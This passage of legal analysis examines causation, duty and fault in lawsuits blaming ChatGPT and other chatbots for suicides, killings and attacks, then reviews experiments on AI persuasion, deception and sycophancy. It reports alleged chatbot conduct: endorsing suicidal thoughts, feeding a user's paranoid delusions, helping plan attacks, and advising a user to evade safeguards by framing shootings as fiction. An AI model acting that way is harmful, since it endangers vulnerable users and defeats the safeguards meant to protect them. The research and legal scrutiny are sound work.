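OpenAI's points address different parts of the family's case. The earlier suicidal thoughts mainly concern cause in fact. The violation of the usage policies concerns proximate cause and comparative fault. The referrals are relevant to all three issues, and to whether OpenAI was careless at all.

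### Cause in fact when the user was already at risk

To apply the but-for test, jurors must ask whether Adam would still have died if OpenAI had taken reasonable care (for the negligence claim) or if ChatGPT had lacked the defect (for the design claim). They should not ask whether he would have died if ChatGPT had not existed.

The family must therefore show, for each alleged flaw, what would probably have happened without it. If the flaw is sycophancy, they must show that a less agreeable chatbot would probably have led to a different outcome. If it is the lack of any alert to parents, they must show that an alert would have reached them in time and that they would have acted on it. The second claim is probably easier to prove because the parents can testify about what they would have done. Claims Journal reports that after the suit, OpenAI announced controls that notify parents if the system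 flags a teenager as possibly in distress. The controls are evidence that such alerts were feasible, but they do not show that an alert would have saved Adam.

His earlier suicidal thoughts show that he was in danger before he used ChatGPT, but not that he would have died when he did without it. Tort law generally requires a defendant to take a victim as he finds him, so it would be no defense that a healthier boy would have survived the same conversations. But that rule helps the family only after they have shown that the conversations made a difference.

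A high starting risk can make this difficult. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 teenagers in Adam's condition would die within a year if they used a safe chatbot, and 15 if they used a defective one. If the defect never prevented a death, it accounts for 5 of the 15, or one third. A parent who knew nothing else about a particular death could not show that the defect had probably caused it. In general, if the risk is *p* without the defect and *q* with it, the defect accounts for (*q* − *p*)/*q* of the deaths, which exceeds one half only if *q* is more than twice *p*. In this example, the defect would have to cause more than 10 additional deaths, or more than 100 if 100 of the teenagers would have died anyway.

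The calculation can underestimate the defect's effect. Some of the 10 might have died in December with a safe chatbot but in March with the defective one. The defect would have shortened their lives by nine months, during which they might have received help, yet the yearly totals would not change. Group statistics also matter less when there is good evidence about the individual.

The chat logs could provide such evidence. In *Carter*, Conrad Roy had begun an attempt and stopped before Michelle Carter told him to go back, so the judge could see what her words had changed. If Adam's chats showed that he moved away from a plan and returned to it after a reply from the chatbot, that would be strong evidence for his parents. OpenAI's case would be stronger if he had settled on a plan before the chatbot wrote anything about it. Excerpts can mislead about this sequence. OpenAI complained that the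 family had quoted selectively, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that these cases involve private information that must be handled sensitively.

Even complete logs show only what Adam typed. Medical records, family and friends could show how he was doing before he started using ChatGPT and whether he got worse afterward. Experts would then disagree about why, as the doctors did in the older suicide cases.

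The referrals could help either side. OpenAI can argue that someone who disregarded more than 100 suggestions to get help would have disregarded a better one. The family can reply that repeated suggestions were never likely to work in a conversation that otherwise encouraged him, and that a safer design would have ended the conversation or alerted someone. Engineers would have to explain what the alternatives were and how users responded to them in testing. Jurors would also need to see what the chatbot wrote before and after each referral, because the number of referrals alone cannot settle the dispute.

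California's substantial-factor wording makes the family's case somewhat easier, because they do not have to prove that ChatGPT contributed more to Adam's death than his illness did. But they probably still have to meet the but-for test by showing that he would not have died without the chatbot's influence. The exception for independent causes is unlikely to apply, because the chatbot allegedly worsened suicidal thoughts he already had.

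### Whether Adam's choice would relieve OpenAI of liability

If the Raines prove cause in fact, OpenAI can argue that Adam's decision was a superseding cause. For merely negligent defendants, *Tate* kept the test of whether the dead person could have decided against suicide. The logs could weaken the Raines' case under that test if they show careful planning, although the New York judges in *Fuller* thought that planning could itself be a symptom of illness.

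The Raines' better argument is that if OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT differently because a distressed teenager might be drawn toward suicide, then the teenager's suicide is the risk that made the design careless. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) supports this reasoning, and *Weirum* adopted a version of it in California. The Washington court's ruling in *Scott* also helps, though it does not bind California courts.

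This argument requires evidence of what OpenAI knew before Adam died. The most useful evidence would be safety tests, internal warnings and testimony from the people who chose the features. OpenAI's defenses also supply some evidence. A company that prohibits conversations about self-harm has presumably foreseen them, and software that sent Adam more than 100 referrals was repeatedly responding to signs of danger. This does not show that any employee had read his messages. The hospital in *Hunt* knew that its patient was in danger because people there had been told. A court would have to decide whether an automated system's response to a user's messages gives the company comparable knowledge.

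The same facts weaken the misuse defense, which can completely defeat a strict liability claim only if the misuse was unforeseeable. OpenAI would struggle to show that it could not have foreseen a teenager talking about suicide when its own policies mentioned suicide. The usage policies may also matter less as a contract, because minors can often disaffirm contracts, as Garcia did on Sewell's behalf.

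### Dividing the fault

Adam's conduct could still reduce the damages. OpenAI could also ask jurors to assign part of the blame to other people whose carelessness contributed. Edelson may have expected this when he accused the company of finding fault with everyone else.

Jurors would have little guidance on what percentage of the fault to assign, as the House of Lords' different answers for Lynch and Corr suggest. Adam was a child, which counts against giving him a large share.

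OpenAI's evidence about Adam's mental health could both help and hurt its defense. The more severe his condition was before he used ChatGPT, the more plausible it is that he would have died anyway. But a severe condition also makes him less to blame for the decision to kill himself and strengthens the argument that he could not resist the impulse. OpenAI can argue in the alternative that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that he was largely responsible for it, but jurors who accept the medical evidence are less likely to accept the second argument. They may reject cause in fact, or they may hold OpenAI liable and assign Adam very little fault.

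His parents face a similar choice. Evidence that he was fragile makes his death easier to foresee and harder to blame on the chatbot.

### The coordinated cases in California

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. California allows a judge to coordinate similar cases from different counties, and the plaintiffs in those seven suits asked to have them coordinated with the Raines' suit. OpenAI supported the request, but Adam's father opposed it.

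Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026. Four more suits had joined by then, so his order covered twelve, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* and the number JCCP 5431. He recommended San Francisco as the site and stayed the cases until a trial judge took over. The stay barred further proceedings on challenges to the pleadings, which postponed any ruling on a demurrer in the Raines' case. He also designated one appellate district to review the proceeding, so a decision by that court on whether a developer owes its users a duty of care could affect all the coordinated cases.

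The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the eight original suits. Five concern the deaths of Raine, Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26), and Joseph Ceccanti (48), and the other three were brought by people who survived. Four of the eight include claims of negligence per se, under which violating a safety law can itself establish carelessness.

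The petition cites the criminal laws on assisting suicide and involuntary manslaughter. The law on assisting suicide may be difficult to use because it requires intent and direct participation, the same requirements on which the parents lost the case over Ozzy Osbourne's music. A chatbot in conversation with a user participates much more directly than a recording does. But a program has no purpose of its own in the ordinary legal sense, and OpenAI's employees presumably did not want anyone to die.

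According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Hart and Honoré would distinguish giving someone information about methods, which provides an opportunity, from endorsing suicidal thoughts, which provides a reason to act. Reinforcing a delusion may be more serious than either, because a person who misunderstands their situation has not made an informed choice. A company can argue that the information was available elsewhere, but that does not answer a claim that its chatbot supplied the motive.

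The suits share many questions about what OpenAI knew and how it tested its models, but causation is different for each person. One jury could find that a defect in a version of ChatGPT contributed to one person's death, and another jury could reasonably find that the same defect had no effect on someone else.

McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that Shamblin's parents claim ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o. If he had also used the earlier version, their lawyers could compare his messages before and after the change. That would be better evidence of causation than a comparison with other people, since he would serve as his own control, but it would not be conclusive, because something else in his life might have changed at about the same time.

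The proceeding has continued to grow, reaching 19 coordinated suits according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Rachel Lanier also helped lead the trial team that won the Los Angeles social media verdict.

### The suits since then

*Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, concerns a suicide after conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. In Garcia's case, Google was a supplier and could argue that another company had built the app. It cannot argue this about Gemini, so duty and causation are more directly at issue.

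Not every suit against OpenAI is part of the California proceeding. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, while state courts considered the cases over her death. Daily Journal (2026) reports that the judge had "substantial doubt" that the state cases would resolve every issue in the federal one. The ruling concerned where the claims should go forward and did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused Soelberg's death.

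In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Like Sewell's last messages, the daughter's conversation took place shortly before she died. A conversation that close to a death is easier to connect with it than one from months earlier, but people who have already decided to die may also want to tell a person or a chatbot. Jurors would have to consider whether the conversation influenced the decision or only recorded it.

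*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking and behavior and that this led to his attempt. Because he survived, he can testify about why he acted and how he understood the replies, and OpenAI can question him. His memory may be unreliable, particularly of a manic period, and he has a financial interest in the case, but the family of a person who died cannot offer comparable evidence. His diagnosis makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from that of the illness, but a developer could also expect a sycophantic chatbot to harm people with bipolar disorder.

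In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe, and cite suicides among the examples of harm. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. A state can try to prove that a company misled the public without proving that its chatbot caused any particular death, so these suits may reveal what OpenAI knew without resolving the causal question the families face.

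The same week, the family of Mathias Habib sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to the family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), he was a healthy 15-year-old at the top of his class, with no history of mental health problems. They allege that over three months ChatGPT turned their talks toward philosophy without his asking, until he came to believe that to live was to suffer and that dying would set him free. They also say a police investigation found no cause for his death in his family or emotional life. They expect the case to join the coordinated proceeding.

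On these allegations, Habib's case is almost the reverse of Raine's, because OpenAI cannot point to years of suicidal thoughts as the most obvious alternative explanation. That does not prove that the chatbot caused his death, because a teenager can hide his distress from his family and the police. To prove causation, the lawyers would need to find the change in his messages and show that the chatbot introduced suicidal ideas rather than only responding to his.

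Foreseeability may be harder to prove in the 15-year-old's case than in Adam's. Adam had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, but a boy who asks whether life is worth living may only be interested in philosophy. If the 15-year-old's messages showed no sign of danger until the end, his family will probably have to argue that it was risky to let someone his age have such conversations at all. OpenAI could answer that teenagers have long read pessimistic philosophers without anyone holding the publishers liable. His family could reply that a chatbot, unlike a book, adapts its argument to the user's answers.

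## Lawsuits over violence by chatbot users, 2025 to 2026

Suzanne Adams, 83, shared a house in Old Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself. According to two lawsuits, he had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT over several months, and it had reinforced his belief that people close to him were trying to kill him.

Adams's estate is suing over conversations in which she took no part. That helps the estate, because she accepted no usage policy, misused no product and made no decision that jurors could count against her. But another person's crime came between the chatbot's replies and her death, and OpenAI had no dealings with her. The lack of dealings does not defeat the claim on its own. Brenda Snell had no dealings with the taxi company, and the Maynards were in another car when the Snapchat user hit them. The estate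 must still show both that the chatbot influenced Soelberg and that its influence led him to attack her.

### Two suits over the Soelberg deaths

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in December 2025. Edelson PC (2026), the bank's law firm, describes the suit as the first wrongful death case to connect a chatbot with a homicide. Later that month Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court. Both estates blame GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, and bring the same kinds of claims, including strict product liability and negligence.

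| | *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | *Lyons v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Adams's estate | Soelberg's estate |
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court, as part of the coordinated California cases | U.S. District Court, Northern District of California |
| Death at issue | Her killing | His suicide |
| Intervening act | A crime against the person who died | An act of the person who died |
| Defendants | OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and twenty unnamed employees and investors | OpenAI companies and Altman |

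According to Fortune (2025), the bank alleges that Altman overrode safety objections to release the model sooner, and that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut testing short. The bank also alleges that OpenAI refused to give it Soelberg's full chat history. The bank quotes conversations he had posted on social media. He chose what to post, so the missing conversations could contain warnings that help OpenAI, or worse replies than those he posted.

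OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because of the state case. According to Daily Journal, the *Colorado River* doctrine allows a federal court to defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. The estate responded in March 2026 that the suicide suit was distinct from the murder suit, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*.

Judge Richard Seeborg agreed on April 13. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasons. He said that whether the model caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and violence was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm. A failure-to-warn claim depends on the risk the company knew or should have known about, and the risk that Soelberg would hurt himself may not be the same as the risk that he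 would hurt Adams.

Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death or whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty of care. But his distinction will matter under the scope-of-risk test. Jurors might find that OpenAI had good reason to expect some ill users to kill themselves but little reason to expect them to attack relatives. Soelberg's estate would then have a stronger case than his mother's estate, even though he killed her. Comparative fault could reduce that advantage, because jurors could assign him much of the responsibility for his own death.

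His estate also faces a difficulty that hers does not, because the killing came before the suicide. If the delusions drove him to both acts, his death resembles the other suicides that families have blamed on chatbots. If he died because he could not live with what he had just done, ChatGPT contributed to his death only by contributing to the killing. There may be no evidence of what he was thinking between the two acts.

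### Feeding a delusion

Both estates mainly allege that ChatGPT confirmed beliefs it should have questioned. For example, according to Courthouse News, the bank alleges that when Soelberg said his mother and her friend had tried to poison him, ChatGPT called this part of a coordinated assassination attempt.

On Hart and Honoré's account, the killing gives OpenAI little defense against this claim, because a man who wrongly believes his mother is trying to murder him has not made an informed choice. If the chatbot strengthened that belief, it also contributed to his motive. The *Arsnow* judges feared that liability for a suicide would lead to liability for a killing, and Adams's estate is asking a court to accept a similar result.

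Cause in fact is a greater problem for both estates. Lyons's complaint describes "a delusional world that Mr. Soelberg was more than ready to believe", and the bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking. Both descriptions suggest that Soelberg already had some of these ideas. Someone with paranoid beliefs can also treat disagreement as proof of a conspiracy, so a more skeptical chatbot might not have changed Soelberg's mind. The estates need evidence that it probably would have.

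The full logs could show when Adams first became part of the delusion. The estates' case would be much stronger if ChatGPT first suggested that she was involved than if Soelberg accused her and ChatGPT agreed. The logs might also show whether he ever doubted his beliefs and how ChatGPT replied. A reply that persuaded him to dismiss a doubt would be better evidence than months of general agreement.

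OpenAI can cite *Meow Media* and argue that very few users react this way. Unlike the killer in that case, Soelberg had allegedly identified in his messages the people he feared. Someone who believes his mother is trying to kill him obviously may be dangerous to her.

### Helping to plan an attack

In April 2025 a gunman opened fire at Florida State University. The widow of a man who died there alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged the attack and helped the gunman plan it. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October the widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says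 Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court had not yet ruled on the motion at that point. A survivor, Reese Gourley, had filed a second federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

OpenAI's ignorance of the plan would be a good defense to a claim that it should have called the police, but a weaker one to a claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman, because the carelessness would then be in ChatGPT's answers. Jurors could judge those answers in light of what he had already typed. Similarly, the gun seller in *Bernethy* could be liable without knowing what his customer planned.

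Having no duty to warn is not a complete defense either. In *Garcia*, another federal judge in Florida found that releasing the product created a duty, even without a special relationship. If the court follows that reasoning, the widow will not need to prove that OpenAI had a duty to control the gunman.

The user's crime gives the company a stronger defense under this theory than under the delusion theory, because a person who asks for help with an attack has presumably already decided to carry it out and knows what he is doing. On Hart and Honoré's account, the chatbot then gave him an opportunity rather than a motive. Under section 449, a company can still be liable for providing an opportunity if it should have guarded against someone using it this way. The widow also alleges that the chatbot encouraged the attack, which would have supplied a motive, but she would need different messages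 to prove that than to prove it helped.

Even proof that a chatbot's help was useful might not be enough to show that it caused a particular death. Suppose a gunman would have killed four people without the help but killed six with it. The help caused two deaths, but if there is no evidence of which two, each family can show only a one-in-three chance that their relative would otherwise have survived. They must show that survival was more likely than not. The families would do better with evidence that the gunman would have given up the plan without the help, because then all six deaths would depend on it. A family could also succeed by linking their relative's death to a particular answer, such as advice that led the gunman to where the person was.

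*Rice v. Paladin* gives the widow's free-speech argument limited support, because the ruling depended on the publisher's concession that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI has no reason to concede such intent. Her stronger argument may be that ChatGPT responded to one user's stated needs, while Paladin's book *Hit Man* gave every reader the same instructions. That makes ChatGPT's answers look more like assistance, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted to assist the user.

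James Gates makes both kinds of allegation in a suit he filed in November 2026. He alleges that his estranged wife tried to kill him in 2025. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he alleges that ChatGPT fueled her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. The suit makes nine claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). OpenAI said it had banned the user and was cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*.

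The two allegations are in tension. The more deluded Gates's wife was, the less her decision protects OpenAI from liability, but a plan for escaping punishment suggests that she knew the act was a crime. Gates can argue both points, because a person can be deluded about her husband and still understand the law. But he would have to show which of her beliefs ChatGPT affected. He would also have to prove that those beliefs were false, since a chatbot is not defective merely because it sympathizes with a wife's account of her marriage that her husband disputes.

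The chat logs are likely to matter more than either spouse's testimony. Gates can testify about the attack but not about why his wife acted. She could explain how the chatbot's replies affected her, but anyone accused of attempted murder has good reason to stay silent or to blame the chatbot.

### Failing to warn the police

The largest group of suits concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a secondary school, and finally herself. Victims' families filed seven suits in California. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported that school staff and students were adding 30 more in September. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reported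 that these brought the number of consumer-harm suits against OpenAI to more than 50. British Columbia's government sued later that month.

In June 2025, OpenAI's safety team flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence. The company banned her account but did not tell the police, and she opened a second account. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. This allegation relies on what whistleblowers told The Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The claimants would have to prove it with testimony or internal records. Altman later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, but an apology does not establish a legal duty or show that a call would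 have prevented the shooting.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that they involve local institutions and policy, including law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. If the court agreed, Canadian judges might decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty, and their decision would not bind American courts. Judging by this argument, OpenAI might also blame those institutions if the cases reach a jury. That would be awkward for the province, which is responsible for some of them and is suing to recover its costs.

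OpenAI's later argument became public on December 7. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a secondhand Chinese summary of the filing, OpenAI denied that a chatbot developer has the special duty that *Tarasoff* placed on therapists. The comparison with therapists has limits. A therapist has agreed to treat a fairly small number of patients, examines them, and is trained to judge whether they are dangerous. OpenAI has no such agreement with its users, and most of their conversations have nothing to do with their mental health.

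The claimants can answer that a special relationship does not require treatment. OpenAI invites people to confide in its product, checks what they write for signs of danger, and can ban them. OpenAI can cite *Nally*, but that court was protecting noncommercial counseling, and a company selling subscriptions has less claim to that protection. However, OpenAI does not have custody of its users either, and this will probably be the hardest point for the claimants to overcome.

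False alarms are another reason for caution. Suppose 100 of a company's 100 million users are planning an attack. A filter that flags 90 of them and one in a thousand of the other users would also flag about 100,000 people who are not planning one. Fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged users would be planning an attack. A duty to report every flag would send the police to many innocent people and might discourage distressed users from writing honestly. This is a strong argument against automatic reporting, but a much weaker one against the Tumbler Ridge claim, because the province alleges that employees had reviewed this user's case and wanted to call the police.

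If there was a duty, the claimants must still show that a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later. They would need evidence of what the police had the power to do and would probably have done. Officers might have found weapons or arranged treatment, or they might have spoken to her once and closed the file. Her crime does not make this harder to prove, and under the reasoning in *Hunt* it would not relieve a company of liability if the company had a duty to warn.

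### Cutting off access

A ban requires no judgment about police powers and does not send police to an innocent person's home. But it also does less to prevent violence, because a banned user can easily return, as Van Rootselaar did with a second account, and one who cannot return may switch to another company's chatbot.

Some claimants allege that an update in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent material. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that after several safety messages she complained about the new model and said she would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, ChatGPT may have had little influence on her in the last months before the shooting. But it could have influenced her plans earlier, and her complaint suggests that a stricter model could change what a user did. Jurors would want to know whether she then planned the attack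 elsewhere or had already finished planning it.

A victim can also ask a court to intervene before worse harm occurs. On April 9, 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco. She alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her while it fueled his delusions about her, and that he had recently left a mental health facility. In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), she sought a temporary restraining order, a longer injunction and early access to evidence. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until May 6, when the court would consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

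The temporary order was meant to protect Doe until the court could hear more evidence, and the court did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused any of the alleged stalking. The order required little of OpenAI, which had already suspended the account. Its practical effect may be that Doe's suit put OpenAI on notice. If OpenAI restored the man's access and he used ChatGPT to plan an attack on her, the company could no longer argue that it didn't know about either of them.

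### What monitoring adds to foreseeability

A chatbot company receives its users' messages, but that alone doesn't prove it understood them. Its knowledge is easier to prove if its software flagged a message, and easier still if an employee read it. The Tumbler Ridge claimants allege that OpenAI received the user's messages, that its software flagged them, and that employees read them. Adams's estate can cite what Soelberg typed, but it would need internal records to show that anybody at OpenAI noticed.

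As in the Raines' case, the safeguards that OpenAI cites in its defense can also be evidence of what it knew. According to ifeng (凤凰网), OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The number of refusals does not show how many similar requests ChatGPT answered.

On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Corley, who is hearing the Tumbler Ridge cases, refused to keep most of the chats sealed. She ruled only on public access, but called ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue", according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The same article summarizes a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. If the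 chats contain this advice, OpenAI will have difficulty arguing that her messages looked harmless, because ChatGPT would have helped her disguise them.

The risk a company detects must also match the harm that follows. Seeborg made this point about the Soelberg suits, reasoning that a flag for suicidal language would help prove that OpenAI should have foreseen a suicide, but not necessarily a killing. Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence match the harm that followed much better, even if they named no victim.

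If monitoring creates liability, companies could choose to monitor less. Negligence law partly prevents this because courts consider what a company should have known as well as what it knew, so deliberate ignorance is not a safe defense. When one company runs a monitoring system, it also becomes harder for a competitor to claim that monitoring is impractical. But courts could discourage careful review if they treated every flag as proof that a crime was foreseeable. It would be fairer to ask what a competent reviewer would have concluded from the messages at the time.

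In an April 2026 post quoted by Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI said it contacts the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The post came after the shooting, so it does not show what the company had promised in June 2025. If a court still used that wording to define reasonable care, the claimants would have to show that an attack seemed imminent eight months before it happened. They would have a better chance under a standard that required only a credible and serious threat, particularly if they can prove that OpenAI's safety staff thought the police should know.

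## Experiments on AI persuasion and on how people assign blame

Chat logs record what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other, but not what the user would have done if the chatbot had answered differently. Researchers can study this by randomly assigning people to different conversations and comparing what they think or do afterward. Psychologists have also described harmful events to members of the public and asked how much each party caused the harm. The answers give some idea of how jurors might react.

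### How far a conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

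The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

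After the conversation in the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is better evidence about behavior than a change in an opinion rating, although giving away part of a small bonus is an easy decision that does the giver no harm.

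The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Opinions moved further in conversations with more checkable claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them inaccurate information.

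When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. This fading matters less in the lawsuits, because several of the users talked to a chatbot for months and some were still talking to it shortly before they died.

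The earlier experiment also found that a conversation with a model was more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. This gives some support to the distinction the California judges drew in *McCollum* between a recording and live interaction with a particular listener. But the difference is one of degree, and the recording in *McCollum* was a song, which has little in common with a persuasive message about policy.

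By contrast, a field experiment found that covert AI persuasion had little effect on political views in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

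| | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because a chatbot cannot force users to read a whole argument. A chatbot company could cite the result to argue that months of ordinary use barely affect what people think.

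But the result doesn't apply well to the lawsuits. The 1-point figure is an average over everyone in the group, including people who may rarely have mentioned the policy, whereas a user who writes about death every night gives a chatbot many chances to influence him. The covert chatbot also had to argue against what people already believed, while the families mostly allege that a chatbot agreed with beliefs or wishes the user already had.

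Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world. This is a reasonable objection to predictions about elections, but it applies less to individual deaths, because a chatbot that pushed a few dozen vulnerable people toward suicide would not measurably change national opinion.

### Persuasion by reasons and by deception

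Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion, unlike manipulation, as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The difference affects whether a choice counts as free, since under Hart and Honoré's principle only an informed decision ends the first actor's responsibility.

Some experiments suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by giving reasons, and a person who gives up a false belief after hearing good evidence has made up his own mind. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which features of a conversation with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Belief still fell by 11.6 points when the researchers removed the instruction to persuade and left the AI free to offer relevant facts and counterarguments. The results differed sharply only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

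But a chatbot can also supply bad evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it and was permitted to lie. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterward than people who heard the case against. Someone who relies on invented facts reasons his way to a decision, but the decision is uninformed, like that of the weak swimmer whose friend falsely promises to rescue him.

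In the same experiments, telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and one recent model almost always refused to promote them. These results could help a family with a design claim. But the experiments are only partly comparable to such a claim, because the researchers instructed their AI to mislead people, and a family does not have to prove that a developer did so.

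Knowing about an attempt to persuade might help people resist it, but the evidence conflicts. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosure does reduce persuasion, but people in that experiment received a much fuller disclosure: they saw the chatbot's actual instructions before a conversation about British policy. People may also find it harder to resist a description of evidence than a political argument. A general notice that a chatbot can influence its users would be closer to the weaker warning in *Just the Facts*.

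People also seem to resist persuasion less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed everyday opinions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they thought an AI could not change its mind, and it persuaded them more. They could have objected at any time. Someone who fails to test an argument because of a mistaken idea about who is making it still decides voluntarily in the ordinary sense, but less carefully than he otherwise would have.

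*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on manipulation with 233 people. The researchers studied financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict, and concluded that AI could steer people in both. The experiment was small, and because the researchers designed the AI to manipulate, it is weaker evidence about a product whose developer had no such aim.

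### Agreement, advice and attachment

Research on sycophancy comes closer to what the families allege. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by comparing 11 AI models with people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. When users of an online forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models told the poster he was not at fault in 51% of cases. The models were also given statements describing harmful acts toward oneself or others, including self-harm. Of the replies that took a position, 47% endorsed the act.

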